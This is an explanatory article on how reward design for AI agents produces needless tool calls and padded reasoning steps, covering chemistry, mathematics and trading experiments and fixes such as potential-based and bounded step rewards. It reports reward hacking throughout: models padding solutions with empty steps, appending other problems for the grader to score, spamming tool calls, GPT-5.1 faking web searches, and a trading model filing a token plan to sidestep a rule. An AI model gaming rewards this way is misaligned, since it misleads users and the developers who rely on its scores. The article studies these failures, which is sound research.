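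F1 also sets a threshold for trying one more call. Another call always adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, but adds 2 to the top only if it matches a required call that is still missing. It therefore raises the expected score only when its probability of matching is more than half the current F1. The short attempt has an F1 of 0.80, so a third call is worth making if it has more than a 40% chance of matching. Under recall alone, any chance above zero is enough.

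### What the precision term changed

Dariani and colleagues trained the same model with three rewards that included precision. Calls fell to between 3.06 and 3.16 per question, almost exactly what the questions required, and every attempt ended with an answer.

The model stopped calling tools because extra calls now lowered its score, which left answering as the only thing to do. Rewards for answers don't explain the change, since two of the three rewards still did not depend on the answer. With the reward that the group chose for its final system, the model got 60% of the questions right, compared with 54% before training.

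The third reward did score the answer, by checking whether it contained the exact values the tools should have returned, but this made training less stable. Only 57% of the numbers in the model's answers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value, so answers often scored lower just because they were rounded.

This comes close to the test for churning described earlier, which removes only the suspect reward. Judging by its scores, the untrained model made about 3.2 calls per question. Training with the recall reward added at least 12 more calls per question, and these extra calls never appeared when the reward included precision.

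The precision term also removed needless calls that no reward had caused. Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, made many tool calls even before any of this training. Its precision was 37%, which implies about seven calls per question. Training on F1 raised its precision to 95%.

The F1-trained Qwen model made 90% of the required calls, fewer than the 93% made by a version trained only to imitate reference chains. A threshold like the 40% one above will sometimes discourage a call needed to answer the question.

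The remedy also requires reference chains, which can go out of date. Ten of the 55 chemistry tools query live services, such as a patent database, whose contents change. Dariani and colleagues dropped 57 of their 1,623 training questions because the recorded results no longer matched what the tools returned. A company that asks an agent to research a new supplier has no reference chain for the task.

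Rewarding recall differs somewhat from rewarding every call, because it credits each required call only once. Repeating a call earns nothing, and the total can't exceed full marks. The model overused its tools because extra calls carried no penalty and might earn reward. Other experiments have rewarded every step, however many the agent took.

### Boats and empty steps

An early example of unlimited step reward comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent to play it in 2016, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

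Language models learned a similar way to collect reward in school mathematics. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small model even for its time, on mathematics questions and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model earned 5 points for a correct final answer. A process reward model also scored each line of its reasoning, with up to 1 point per step, and training added those scores together.

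Gao and colleagues published one of the resulting solutions, to a problem about finding the tenth term of a number sequence. The model's first steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula". Each scored above 0.95, although none of them states a pattern, a number or a formula. Much later, "Step ready" scored 0.12 and "Step nothing" scored 0.13. The whole attempt earned 146.42 points. Since no step can earn more than 1 point, the attempt must have had more than 140 steps.

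With those rewards, the correct answer hardly matters. Six empty steps at 0.9 each earn more than the 5 points for solving the problem, and even at the lower reward for "Step nothing", 39 steps are enough. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the flat payment per action outweighed the share of value.

Accuracy fell as a result. The untrained model solved 24.9% of the test problems, and training on correct answers alone raised that to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training data and fell further in later passes.

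Gao and colleagues also replaced the step scores with a single score from a model that judged the whole solution. Accuracy was again 30.6%, and the solutions were about as long as those from training on correct answers alone. Any learned judge makes mistakes, which could also explain the harm from step scores, but the judge did no visible harm when it gave only one reward per solution.

They also tested the reward without training anything. They took correct solutions and padded them artificially, either by adding nonsense steps at the end or by repeating a step from the middle. The process reward model gave the padded versions much higher totals than the originals. The flaw was therefore in the reward before any model had learned to exploit it, and a developer could have found it with a few edited examples and no training run. Deducting a fixed amount per step didn't reliably fix it, because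 padded solutions could still come out ahead. (The group's own remedies, which limit what the steps can earn in total, did restore accuracy.)

The way Gao and colleagues trained the process reward model probably contributed. To label a step as correct or incorrect, they had another model complete the solution eight times from that point, and counted the step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. An empty step easily passes this test because the solution can still succeed from there. The label records whether a step has ruined the solution, so a designer who rewards it as a measure of progress will reward steps that do nothing.

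### Inflation and collapse

Adding up the step scores seems to cause the trouble, so a natural fix is to average them. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried this and three other ways of using step scores. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with a process reward model that marked each step as correct or incorrect and then assessed the whole solution.

The averaging method based 60% of the reward on the verdict and 40% on the share of steps marked correct. That share can't exceed 1, so the model couldn't increase its reward without limit by adding steps, but the number of steps grew anyway. In one published example, the model solved a problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 steps later, spreading simple additions over several lines.

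Splitting steps raises the reward because it reduces the fraction of steps that are wrong. Suppose a solution has five steps and one is wrong. The step part of the reward is then 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19 and leaves the wrong one unchanged, the step part rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, although the answer is no better. This method had the lowest test accuracy of the four.

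A second method dropped the training signal for any step whose mark disagreed with the overall result, so that the model would not be penalised for correct steps in failed solutions or rewarded for wrong steps in successful ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew even more than under averaging. Rahman and colleagues found that the process reward model performed poorly on long solutions and marked few steps in them wrong, so almost every step kept its credit.

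The third method produced the opposite result, with the model learning to put its whole solution into one step. Each step earned 1 divided by the number of steps in the attempt if it was correct, or minus that amount if it was wrong. A fully correct solution therefore earned 1 point in total, however many steps it had. But the training algorithm compared each step with the average step across all the attempts at a problem. Suppose one attempt has a single correct step, worth 1, and another has five correct steps, worth 0.2 each. The average over the six steps is 0.33, so the single step is 0.67 above average and each of the five is 0.13 below it. Training therefore discourages the five-step solution, even though it has no errors.

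The step count collapsed because the model had changed where it put the step markers, not because it had become more efficient. A single step can hold as much text as five, so a developer who judged the agent's efficiency by its step count would have been misled by both the high count and the low one.

The fourth method based reward only on the final verdict, so steps earned nothing, but the model still learned to do surplus work. At first it could write anything after its answer, and it learned to append a different problem that it could already solve. The process reward model graded that one instead. Training reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

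Step scores did have some value. The second method had the highest test accuracy of the four, averaging 44.0% over three sets of problems, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone.

### Tool calls in teams of agents

The mathematics experiments rewarded lines of text, which do little more than make the user wait and use some computation. Tool calls can cost money or change things in the world, but there is less evidence on the effects of rewarding them directly.

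*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 papers and other sources on training teams of agents, in which one agent typically hands out parts of a task to others. One recurring failure it lists is "tool-spam", in which models make many redundant tool calls because training rewards successful ones. A call can count as successful just by running without an error, so this reward is very close to the point per search in the opening example of the supplier's bankruptcy. Two of the surveyed systems avoid the problem by making the reward for a call depend on whether the task succeeds.

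Zhang describes similar padding in other kinds of activity. Agents lengthen their messages to one another when a judge scores them. A coordinating agent that earns a bonus for parallel work may start helpers that do nothing useful, a risk that the Chinese developer Moonshot had to design around when it trained Kimi K2.5. These behaviors plausibly share a cause. However, the survey gives no figures for tool-spam, so it supports the claim that the problem occurs but can't show how large it is.

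### The nearest case in a frontier model

No developer of the most capable models appears to have published a count of the extra tool calls that a step reward caused. The closest report is from OpenAI about GPT-5.1, which went into use in late 2025.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched for information. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and class it as a new form of reward hacking. In a post quoted by a forum user, Jayjader, OpenAI wrote that a training bug had "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use". According to the same passage, calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour once the public was using it.

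The behaviour persisted in a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, lists it among tests for deception as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do this, without looking at data from actual use. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation, but the actual rate was 35.2, or about one turn in 2,800. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

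This case has the main features of churning. Training rewarded the model for using a tool whether or not the use was worthwhile, and the model went on to use the tool for show with customers. Unlike in the small experiments, the pointless call also misled the user about how the model had reached its answer. A customer who saw a web search in the log would have trusted the answer more than it deserved.

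But the report doesn't establish that GPT-5.1 made *more* calls than it otherwise would have. Williams and colleagues measured how often the behaviour occurred, not how many calls the model made, and they had no version trained without the bug for comparison. The name in the system card also suggests a second possible reason for the behaviour, since a model that calculates instead of searching has no sources to cite.

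### Small models and short tasks

The controlled results all come from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies now sell as agents. It isn't clear whether larger models would pad their work more or less. A more capable model might find a flaw in its reward sooner, but it might also solve more of its tasks honestly and so have less to gain from padding.

The experiments also made the effect easy to see. Dariani and colleagues compared their rewards on a model with no prior training on example solutions, so that nothing would mask a bad reward. Developers usually train a model on such examples first, and the habits learned from them might delay or reduce the excess.

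None of the controlled experiments tested the simplest scheme, a fixed reward for every tool call. The chemistry experiment used real tools but rewarded only calls on a list. Gao and colleagues rewarded every step, but their steps were lines of reasoning. The two results agree, so a fixed reward per call is probably no safer than either scheme, but this is an inference.

Short tasks are the limitation most likely to make the published figures too low. The chemistry questions needed at most six calls. The budget cut the model off at about 16, and the recall reward would not have stopped it there. An agent that works on a software bug for 64 turns, or on a research question for several hundred, has much more room for unnecessary calls, and its developers are much less likely to have a list of the calls it needed.

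## The case for rewarding only the result

Most of the padding in those experiments came from rewarding something short of a finished task, so the obvious fix is to reward only the finished task. If a search earns nothing, a twentieth search can raise the agent's score only by improving the answer. The agent gains nothing by splitting steps, repeating lookups or writing "Step ready". The developer doesn't need a reference chain or a second model to score the steps, and the agent is still free to find a route nobody had thought of. In the earlier worked example, removing the flat reward eliminated all but one of the needless actions.

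### Why DeepSeek checked answers by rule

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. In training, the model attempted mathematics and coding problems and received a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*. A program checked each result by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the code. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes further rules for the format and language of the response.

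*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that its training relied on fixed rules because a model may find shortcuts that fool a learned judge, and the risk grows as training goes on. This applies whether the judge scores steps or whole answers, and in the mathematics experiments models learned to fool both kinds. So rewarding only the result protects best against padding when the check on that result is harder to fool than another model.

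In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek added learned preference models to its rule-based rewards. These models scored responses for helpfulness and safety, which a program can't check the way it checks a sum.

Other leading developers have since disclosed rewarding more than the result. Kimi K2.5 received a bonus for parallel work, and a bug in GPT-5.1's training rewarded the use of a web tool. OpenAI hadn't meant to reward that tool use. Even a company that intends to reward only results may need to check that its training code does so.

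### How one right answer rewards every call

An outcome reward gives no credit for a call itself, but the training algorithm still needs a rule for which calls to reinforce. GRPO computes an *advantage* for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. With an outcome reward, the same advantage applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt.

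Suppose an agent attempts one question four times. Two attempts are right. One of these makes 2 tool calls, and the other makes the same 2 calls plus 8 that add nothing. The other two attempts are wrong. Each right attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1. In the long attempt, the eight extra calls get the same +1 as the two that found the answer.

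(Many versions of GRPO also average over the length of each attempt. A call in the long attempt then changes the model less than a call in the short one, but the useless calls still count as much as the useful ones beside them.)

If extra calls don't affect the answer, training on outcome rewards neither adds nor removes them. Long attempts then fail as often as short ones, so over thousands of groups the −1s cancel the +1s. This one group therefore doesn't show that outcome rewards cause useless calls.

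An outcome reward encourages calls that occasionally help, even when they cost more than they're worth. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and each further search catches half of the remaining errors. The first search raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, the second by 2.5, the third by 1.25 and the fourth by about 0.6. If a right answer is worth $1 to the customer and a search costs 1 cent, the first three searches are worth making and the fourth isn't. An outcome reward still favours the fourth and fifth, because they raise the chance of success and the reward deducts nothing for them. This incentive weakens as the gains shrink, and by the tenth search it would be too small to detect in training, but the reward never discourages another search. This may partly explain why tool use rose when Zeng and colleagues rewarded only correct answers.

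Spreading credit evenly also punishes the good calls in a failed attempt, which is the credit assignment problem again. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* by scoring each call separately.

Ma and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether each call was necessary and well executed, and added its scores to the outcome reward. On seven sets of factual questions, this raised average accuracy under GRPO modestly compared with rewarding the answer alone, from 46.9% to 48.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 42.3% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. When they compared call scores across the group in GRPO's usual way, the agent learned to make fewer calls instead of better ones. In the version that worked, they compared each call only with calls at the same point in other attempts and gave the call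 scores a hundredth of the weight of the final answer.

### Searches triggered by a label

If an outcome reward leaves the choice of tools unsupervised, the model may learn to choose them for odd reasons. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually call for a code runner. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and no other reward.

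In each training run, the researchers attached a label to every factual question and to none of the mathematics questions. One label looked like an entry from a web index, another was a tag with the word "reference", and the third was an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. The content of the labels had no bearing on whether a question needed a search.

Yang and colleagues then gave the trained model mathematics problems in two versions, with and without the label. They treated any web search on these problems as needless, since looking things up doesn't help with a calculation. The difference in searches between the two versions shows how many the label caused.

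| Label | Test problems | Search rate with label | Search rate without label | With label, after training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | School arithmetic | 40.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Web index | Harder mathematics | 22.6% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Reference tag | School arithmetic | 21.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Reference tag | Harder mathematics | 9.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Answer format | School arithmetic | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
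| Answer format | Harder mathematics | 23.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The high rates depended on the label, which created a misleading pattern in the training data. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on the same questions without any label, its search rate on mathematics never went above 4%, even if the label appeared in the test, compared with at most 0.4% for the untrained model. Ordinary outcome training therefore added only a few needless searches.

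Such a pattern could easily occur by accident. A developer might collect factual questions from a source where every question specifies the same answer format, and the model might learn to search when it sees that format. The reward wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly.

However, the label had this effect only when it was strongly associated with factual questions. Yang and colleagues repeated the answer-format experiment with the label on some mathematics questions too. When 80% of the labelled questions were factual, the label still raised the search rate on the harder mathematics by about 12 percentage points, but at 70% the effect disappeared. A defender of outcome rewards could fairly reply that the data caused the problem, and that a more varied set of questions would have fixed it without a new reward.

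The effect also depended on what the model had learned. Attaching programming labels to the mathematics questions caused little extra use of the code runner on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model had become good at searching but had barely improved at mathematics, so it had no reliable habit of running code for the label to trigger. The label's meaning mattered as well, since attaching a programming label to the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. Their explanation is plausible but not well tested, because the experiment used only two tools and one run for each condition. If it is right, agents will become more prone to such habits as they get better at using their tools.

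The last column of the table shows the results after Yang and colleagues added a penalty for needless tool calls. During training, GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. Each call it judged needless lowered the reward by 0.5. Necessary calls added nothing, so the model being trained had no reason to make calls for credit. Needless searches almost vanished. Accuracy on school arithmetic with the web-index label rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

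The published results for the penalty are impressive, but they cover only mathematics, where giving up web searches does no harm. They don't show whether the model also gave up searches it needed on factual questions, which could well have happened. In the main experiment, no mathematics question carried a label during training, so the penalty can't have directly taught the model to ignore the label on mathematics questions. It may have made the model search less in general.

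The penalty was also severe, since two needless calls cancel a right answer and leave the model with the same score as if it had guessed wrong immediately. The judge had instructions to count double-checking as needless, even though a quick check on an important answer can be worth far more than the effort it takes.

### Trading agents that pay their own fees

Trading looks like an ideal test for rewarding only the result. Profit is a single number, it is known quickly, and it already accounts for the fee on every trade. An agent that trades too much ends up with less money, whereas a broker paid by commission earns more from the extra trades.

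The company Nof1 ran a public contest of this kind, Alpha Arena, from October 17 to November 3, 2025. It gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies and allowed them to borrow more. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model the latest prices and its account status, and the model could buy, sell, hold or close a position. Nof1 explains in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that the models' single goal was to maximise profit and that their instructions included the expected fees.

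In test runs before the launch, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results. They took quick, tiny gains, which the fees wiped out. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to require a plan for leaving each position and to encourage fewer, larger trades. The live season therefore shows how the models behaved after Nof1 had already encouraged them to trade less often.

Four of the six still lost money. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, GPT-5 lost $6,267, Gemini 2.5 Pro $5,671, Grok 4 $4,531 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 $3,081, while Qwen3 Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek gained $489. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the same two winners but gives different closing balances for the losers, so the individual losses are uncertain. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38.

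Gemini paid $1,331 in fees in 17 days, or 13% of its starting money. At that pace, its costs would reach about 286% of its starting money in a year, 14 times the usual warning level for brokers. If a human broker had run the account on commission, a regulator would suspect churning. But nobody paid Gemini per trade, so the high cost ratio here shows excessive trading without a commission motive.

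Fees weren't the main reason for the losses either. They accounted for roughly a quarter of Gemini's, and the rest came from bets that went wrong. Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, and won the contest.

The trades were still probably needless. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated a trader who picked positions at random in the same six currencies, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. The six models' results looked no better than the random ones. If a trade has no expected gain before costs, it will lose money on average once those costs are paid.

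The models could also hold a position without trading. Claude held one Bitcoin position for almost 16 hours, although each of 443 consecutive prompts gave it a chance to sell. In one trial before the launch, Nof1 barred a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from holding more than three times in a row. The model's private reasoning included complaints about the limit, and it filed a new "trading plan" as a formality before going back to holding. The rule requiring activity had therefore caused another needless action.

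A later round gave eight models $10,000 for each of four two-week contests in US technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that they lost about a third of the money overall and made a profit in only 6 of the 32 results. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. Both had the same goal and the same prompt, so the ninefold difference must come from the models themselves.

### Two larger fleets

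Contests with a handful of models can't separate habit from luck very well. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two much larger groups of agents that their laboratory ran. In the first, 3,505 customers funded agents that traded speculative tokens with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. In the second, several hundred agents traded cryptocurrency contracts from June to August, mostly with pretend money at live prices.

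The first group paid a fee of 2.3% on every swap. An agent that moved all its money into a token and back out ten times would lose 37% to fees even if prices never changed. The median account ended with about half its starting value, and 16% of the accounts made a profit. The agents acted on only about 4% of the system's prompts, but the prompts came every five minutes and the fees were high, so even acting that rarely was expensive.

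The second group paid far less in fees, and its results suggest that poor choices of trades hurt it more than fees or trading too often. Between June 8 and July 26 it lost $217,000 at a standard fee of 0.055% on each side of a trade, and it would still have lost $148,000 without any fees. Its agents held positions for about two hours, much like human customers on the same exchange, but closed 41% of them at a profit, compared with 50% for the humans.

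Frequent trading was sometimes associated with worse results. The median position held for less than an hour lost 0.15% of the account, while the median position held for a day or more gained 0.23%. This comparison doesn't prove that holding positions longer improves results, since an agent may close a position quickly because it is already losing. Barton and colleagues also found that a prompt urging restraint gave the best results of those they compared, though they consider the finding provisional.

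Much of the activity came from the customers and the software, and none of it was churning, because no agent earned anything by trading. Customers set the trading frequency on a five-point slider, and in the second group their written instructions often pushed agents above the rate they had set. Among agents that chased rising prices, those at the top frequency setting had 128 forced closures, in which the exchange ends a position because its losses have used up the money behind it. Those at lower settings had none in 411 positions. The software also showed agents only the top three rising contracts, and they picked the third 1.75 times as often as they would have if it had ranked fourth and not been shown.

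Another set of simulations suggests that the trouble extends to stocks and to less frequent prompting. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade 56 large US stocks in 91 runs. The models made decisions once every five trading days, paid realistic costs, and could leave the portfolio unchanged. They made 9,101 trades, and replacing the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector would have produced about the same results. The stocks they sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days.

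The trading evidence shows that telling a model to maximise profit after fees doesn't stop it from making pointless trades. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training on profit. The models in Alpha Arena were instructed to pursue profit but had no extra training for the task, so profit was never a reward that changed their weights. These contests haven't shown what a model would do after thousands of training rounds in which overtrading lowered its score.

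### Putting the cost into the result

Defenders of outcome rewards have a good answer to the problem of free calls: if a result that took ten searches is worth less to the customer than the same result after two, the developer should score it lower. The agent would still get no reward for individual steps, but its final score would be the value of the answer minus the cost of producing it. In the worked example, the agent then stops after seven actions, as the client would. In trading, the account balance already reflects the cost of each trade, but for searches the developer has to choose how much to deduct, which is in effect a penalty for each action.

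An agent can learn slowly from a final score, even a correct one. A trading fee is known exactly and immediately, but its effect on the final profit is mixed with price movements many times larger. In Wang's simulations, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The uncertainty in a run's yearly skill, after adjusting for the overall market, was typically about 7.2 points. Averaging over *n* independent runs reduces that to 7.2/√*n*, so a developer would need about 52 year-long runs to distinguish a real edge of 2% a year from luck. A wasteful trade that costs a tenth of a percent is far harder to detect.

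A harder problem is that many tasks have no result that anyone can check soon or easily. Suppose the agent from the opening example reports that a supplier has never gone bankrupt. To check this, somebody has to repeat the search, probably more thoroughly than the agent did. If the agent missed something, the company may find out only when the supplier fails to deliver. Advice about retirement savings can take decades to prove right or wrong. A vendor that bills by the outcome has the same problem.

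Developers can train on questions with known answers and hope that the agent's habits carry over to other questions, but the experiments with labels show that habits can carry over in unexpected ways. Or they can have another model judge the result, which brings back the weakness that DeepSeek used rules to avoid. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that a reliable judge is inherently difficult to build for some tasks. A judge that can't verify an answer may instead reward signs of effort, such as a long list of sources or a log full of searches. The agent would then be earning reward for activity again, even though the developer set out to reward only the result.

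## The case for rewarding steps within a fixed total

An agent that spends 64 turns fixing a software bug learns slowly if it gets only one score at the end. Some researchers therefore want to keep scoring the steps but arrange the scores so that padding can't raise their total the way it did in the mathematics experiments. The agent would still learn which turns went well, but would gain nothing by adding useless ones.

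### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that can barely stay upright will almost never reach a distant goal by luck, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, and collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

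Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a numerical example. A rider loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the trainer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1. After slightly more than a hundred of these round trips, the rider has earned more than it would by going straight to the goal.

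The trainer can fix this by also taking away 3 points for each move back. An agent that goes forward and back then loses 2 points, the same as before the trainer added anything. Klassen's lecture slides present a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that generalizes this fix.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

The trainer first gives every state a number, called its *potential* and written Φ. A state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next, and a sensible trainer gives higher potentials to states closer to success. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it earns a step reward of

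γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. If γ is 1, the step reward is the rise or fall in potential.

Over three steps, from *s*₀ to *s*₃, the discounted step rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀).

The potential of each state in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. For any number of steps *n*, this leaves γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀), whatever steps the agent took.

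Suppose a coding agent can move between a settings file and a test file. If it earns 1 point each time it opens a file, a round trip earns 2 points and a hundred round trips earn 200. Now suppose the agent is instead rewarded for the change in potential, with no discounting, and the settings file has a potential of 2 and the test file has a potential of 5. Moving to the test file earns 3 points and moving back loses 3, so a hundred round trips earn a total of 0.

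The γ in the formula matters when future rewards are discounted. If γ is 0.9 and the trainer rewards the plain change in potential, the agent gets 3 for going to the test file and loses only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for coming back, a net gain of 0.3. Multiplying the new state's potential by γ removes that gain.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates this kind of reward to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, however many hills the route crossed. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from the same intuition, that step rewards around any loop should sum to zero, and add that a generalised form of this condition is necessary and sufficient for leaving the best behaviour unchanged.

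The theorem is that adding potential-based reward never changes which behaviour is best. With the added reward, the expected total from a state *s* is the original expected total minus Φ(*s*). The agent is already in *s*, so the deduction is the same whatever it does next. If one plan is 5 points better than another without the step rewards, it is still 5 points better with them. Klassen points out that nearly best behaviour also stays nearly best, which matters because training rarely finds the very best.

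### What the guarantee requires

Without discounting, the theorem requires that every attempt eventually ends and that the potential is zero at the end. To see why the second condition matters, suppose the state includes the number of searches so far and a trainer sets the potential equal to that number. Each search then earns 1 point, just as in the scheme that causes churning. But the potential drops to zero when the attempt ends, so an agent that made 20 searches loses all 20 points. Without this final deduction, the agent would keep the points and again have a reason to make needless searches.

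A developer could easily make that mistake when a budget cuts an attempt short. If the agent runs out of turns in a state with high potential and the software doesn't deduct that potential, the agent keeps the reward for progress on a task it never completed.

A fixed total still allows step rewards to come at different times. Suppose the potential is an estimate of the agent's chance of success, and a bad decision on turn 3 lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1. The agent loses 0.5 on turn 3, instead of waiting for a failure on turn 64 that could have many causes.

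To benefit from that timing, the developer needs a training algorithm that credits each turn separately, which ordinary GRPO doesn't do. All the attempts in a group start from the same task, so potential-based reward adds the same amount to each attempt's score. GRPO then removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average, so the added reward would neither help nor harm training.

Even then, the gain may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared this method with ordinary step rewards on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. However, the method's results depended much less on the size of the rewards, which saves some trial and error in setting them.

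### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues, whose mathematics model received 146 points for a solution full of empty steps, found two ways to limit the reward for steps. Both start from the process reward model's score for each step.

*Clip* subtracts a threshold η from the score and replaces any positive result with zero. If *p* is the score, the step earns

min(*p* − η, 0).

A good step earns nothing and a poor one loses points, so the total can never rise above zero and extra steps can't increase it.

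*Delta* pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns nothing, because the check on the final answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. In a solution with four steps, the total is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + (*p*₂ − *p*₃) + *p*₃ + 0 = *p*₁.

The total reward for steps always equals the first step's score, which is at most 1. A correct final answer earned 5 points in these experiments, so no set of steps could earn more.

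Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and the threshold for Clip is 0.7. We then insert ten empty steps, each scoring 0.95, after the second step.

| Rule | Four steps | With ten empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| Clip | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under Clip, each empty step that scores below the threshold lowers the solution's total. "Step nothing", which scored 0.13 in the published example, would subtract 0.57 each time it appeared. When Gao and colleagues tested the rules on artificially padded solutions, the total under Clip fell as the padding grew.

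Neither rule has the guarantee of the 1999 theorem. Under Clip, a step can only lose points, so a model might do best by writing as few steps as possible. Under Delta, the scores of the middle steps cancel, as they would with a potential, but the first step's score stays in the total. In the published example, the empty first step, "Understand pattern", scored 0.98, and Delta would still reward it.

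The bounds stopped the collapse in accuracy that plain step scores had caused. Qwen2-1.5B solved 30.3% of the competition problems with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% after training on correct answers alone.

The gain over rewarding only the answer was therefore less than a point. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, adding the bounded step rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when each model always chose its most likely next word, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points when the models chose words at random according to their probabilities. These results show that bounding prevents the damage, but they give a developer only a weak reason to add step scores for short mathematics problems.

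### Judging an attempt by its weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose dropping the sum. Researchers already used process reward models to choose among finished answers, and they typically judged each answer by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, applies the same rule in training. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and every later step receives zero.

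Suppose five steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, where a negative score means the step is probably wrong. Standard training credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The third step then gets −0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 = +0.5, because the later steps outweigh its negative score. PURE gives the first three steps −0.6 each and the last two zero. Ten more steps at 0.8 would raise the sum from 2 to 10, but the lowest score would still be −0.6.

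Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on steps people had marked right or wrong. They then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 math problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five sets of competition-level problems.

| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
| Weakest step only | 49.3% |
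| Weakest step, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |
| Sum of step scores | About 30% after 80 rounds |

Training on the sum collapsed at round 25. The weakest-step method learned faster than training on correct answers, and on one test it reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many rounds. It also needed no answer key, which would be valuable for tasks whose results nobody can check.

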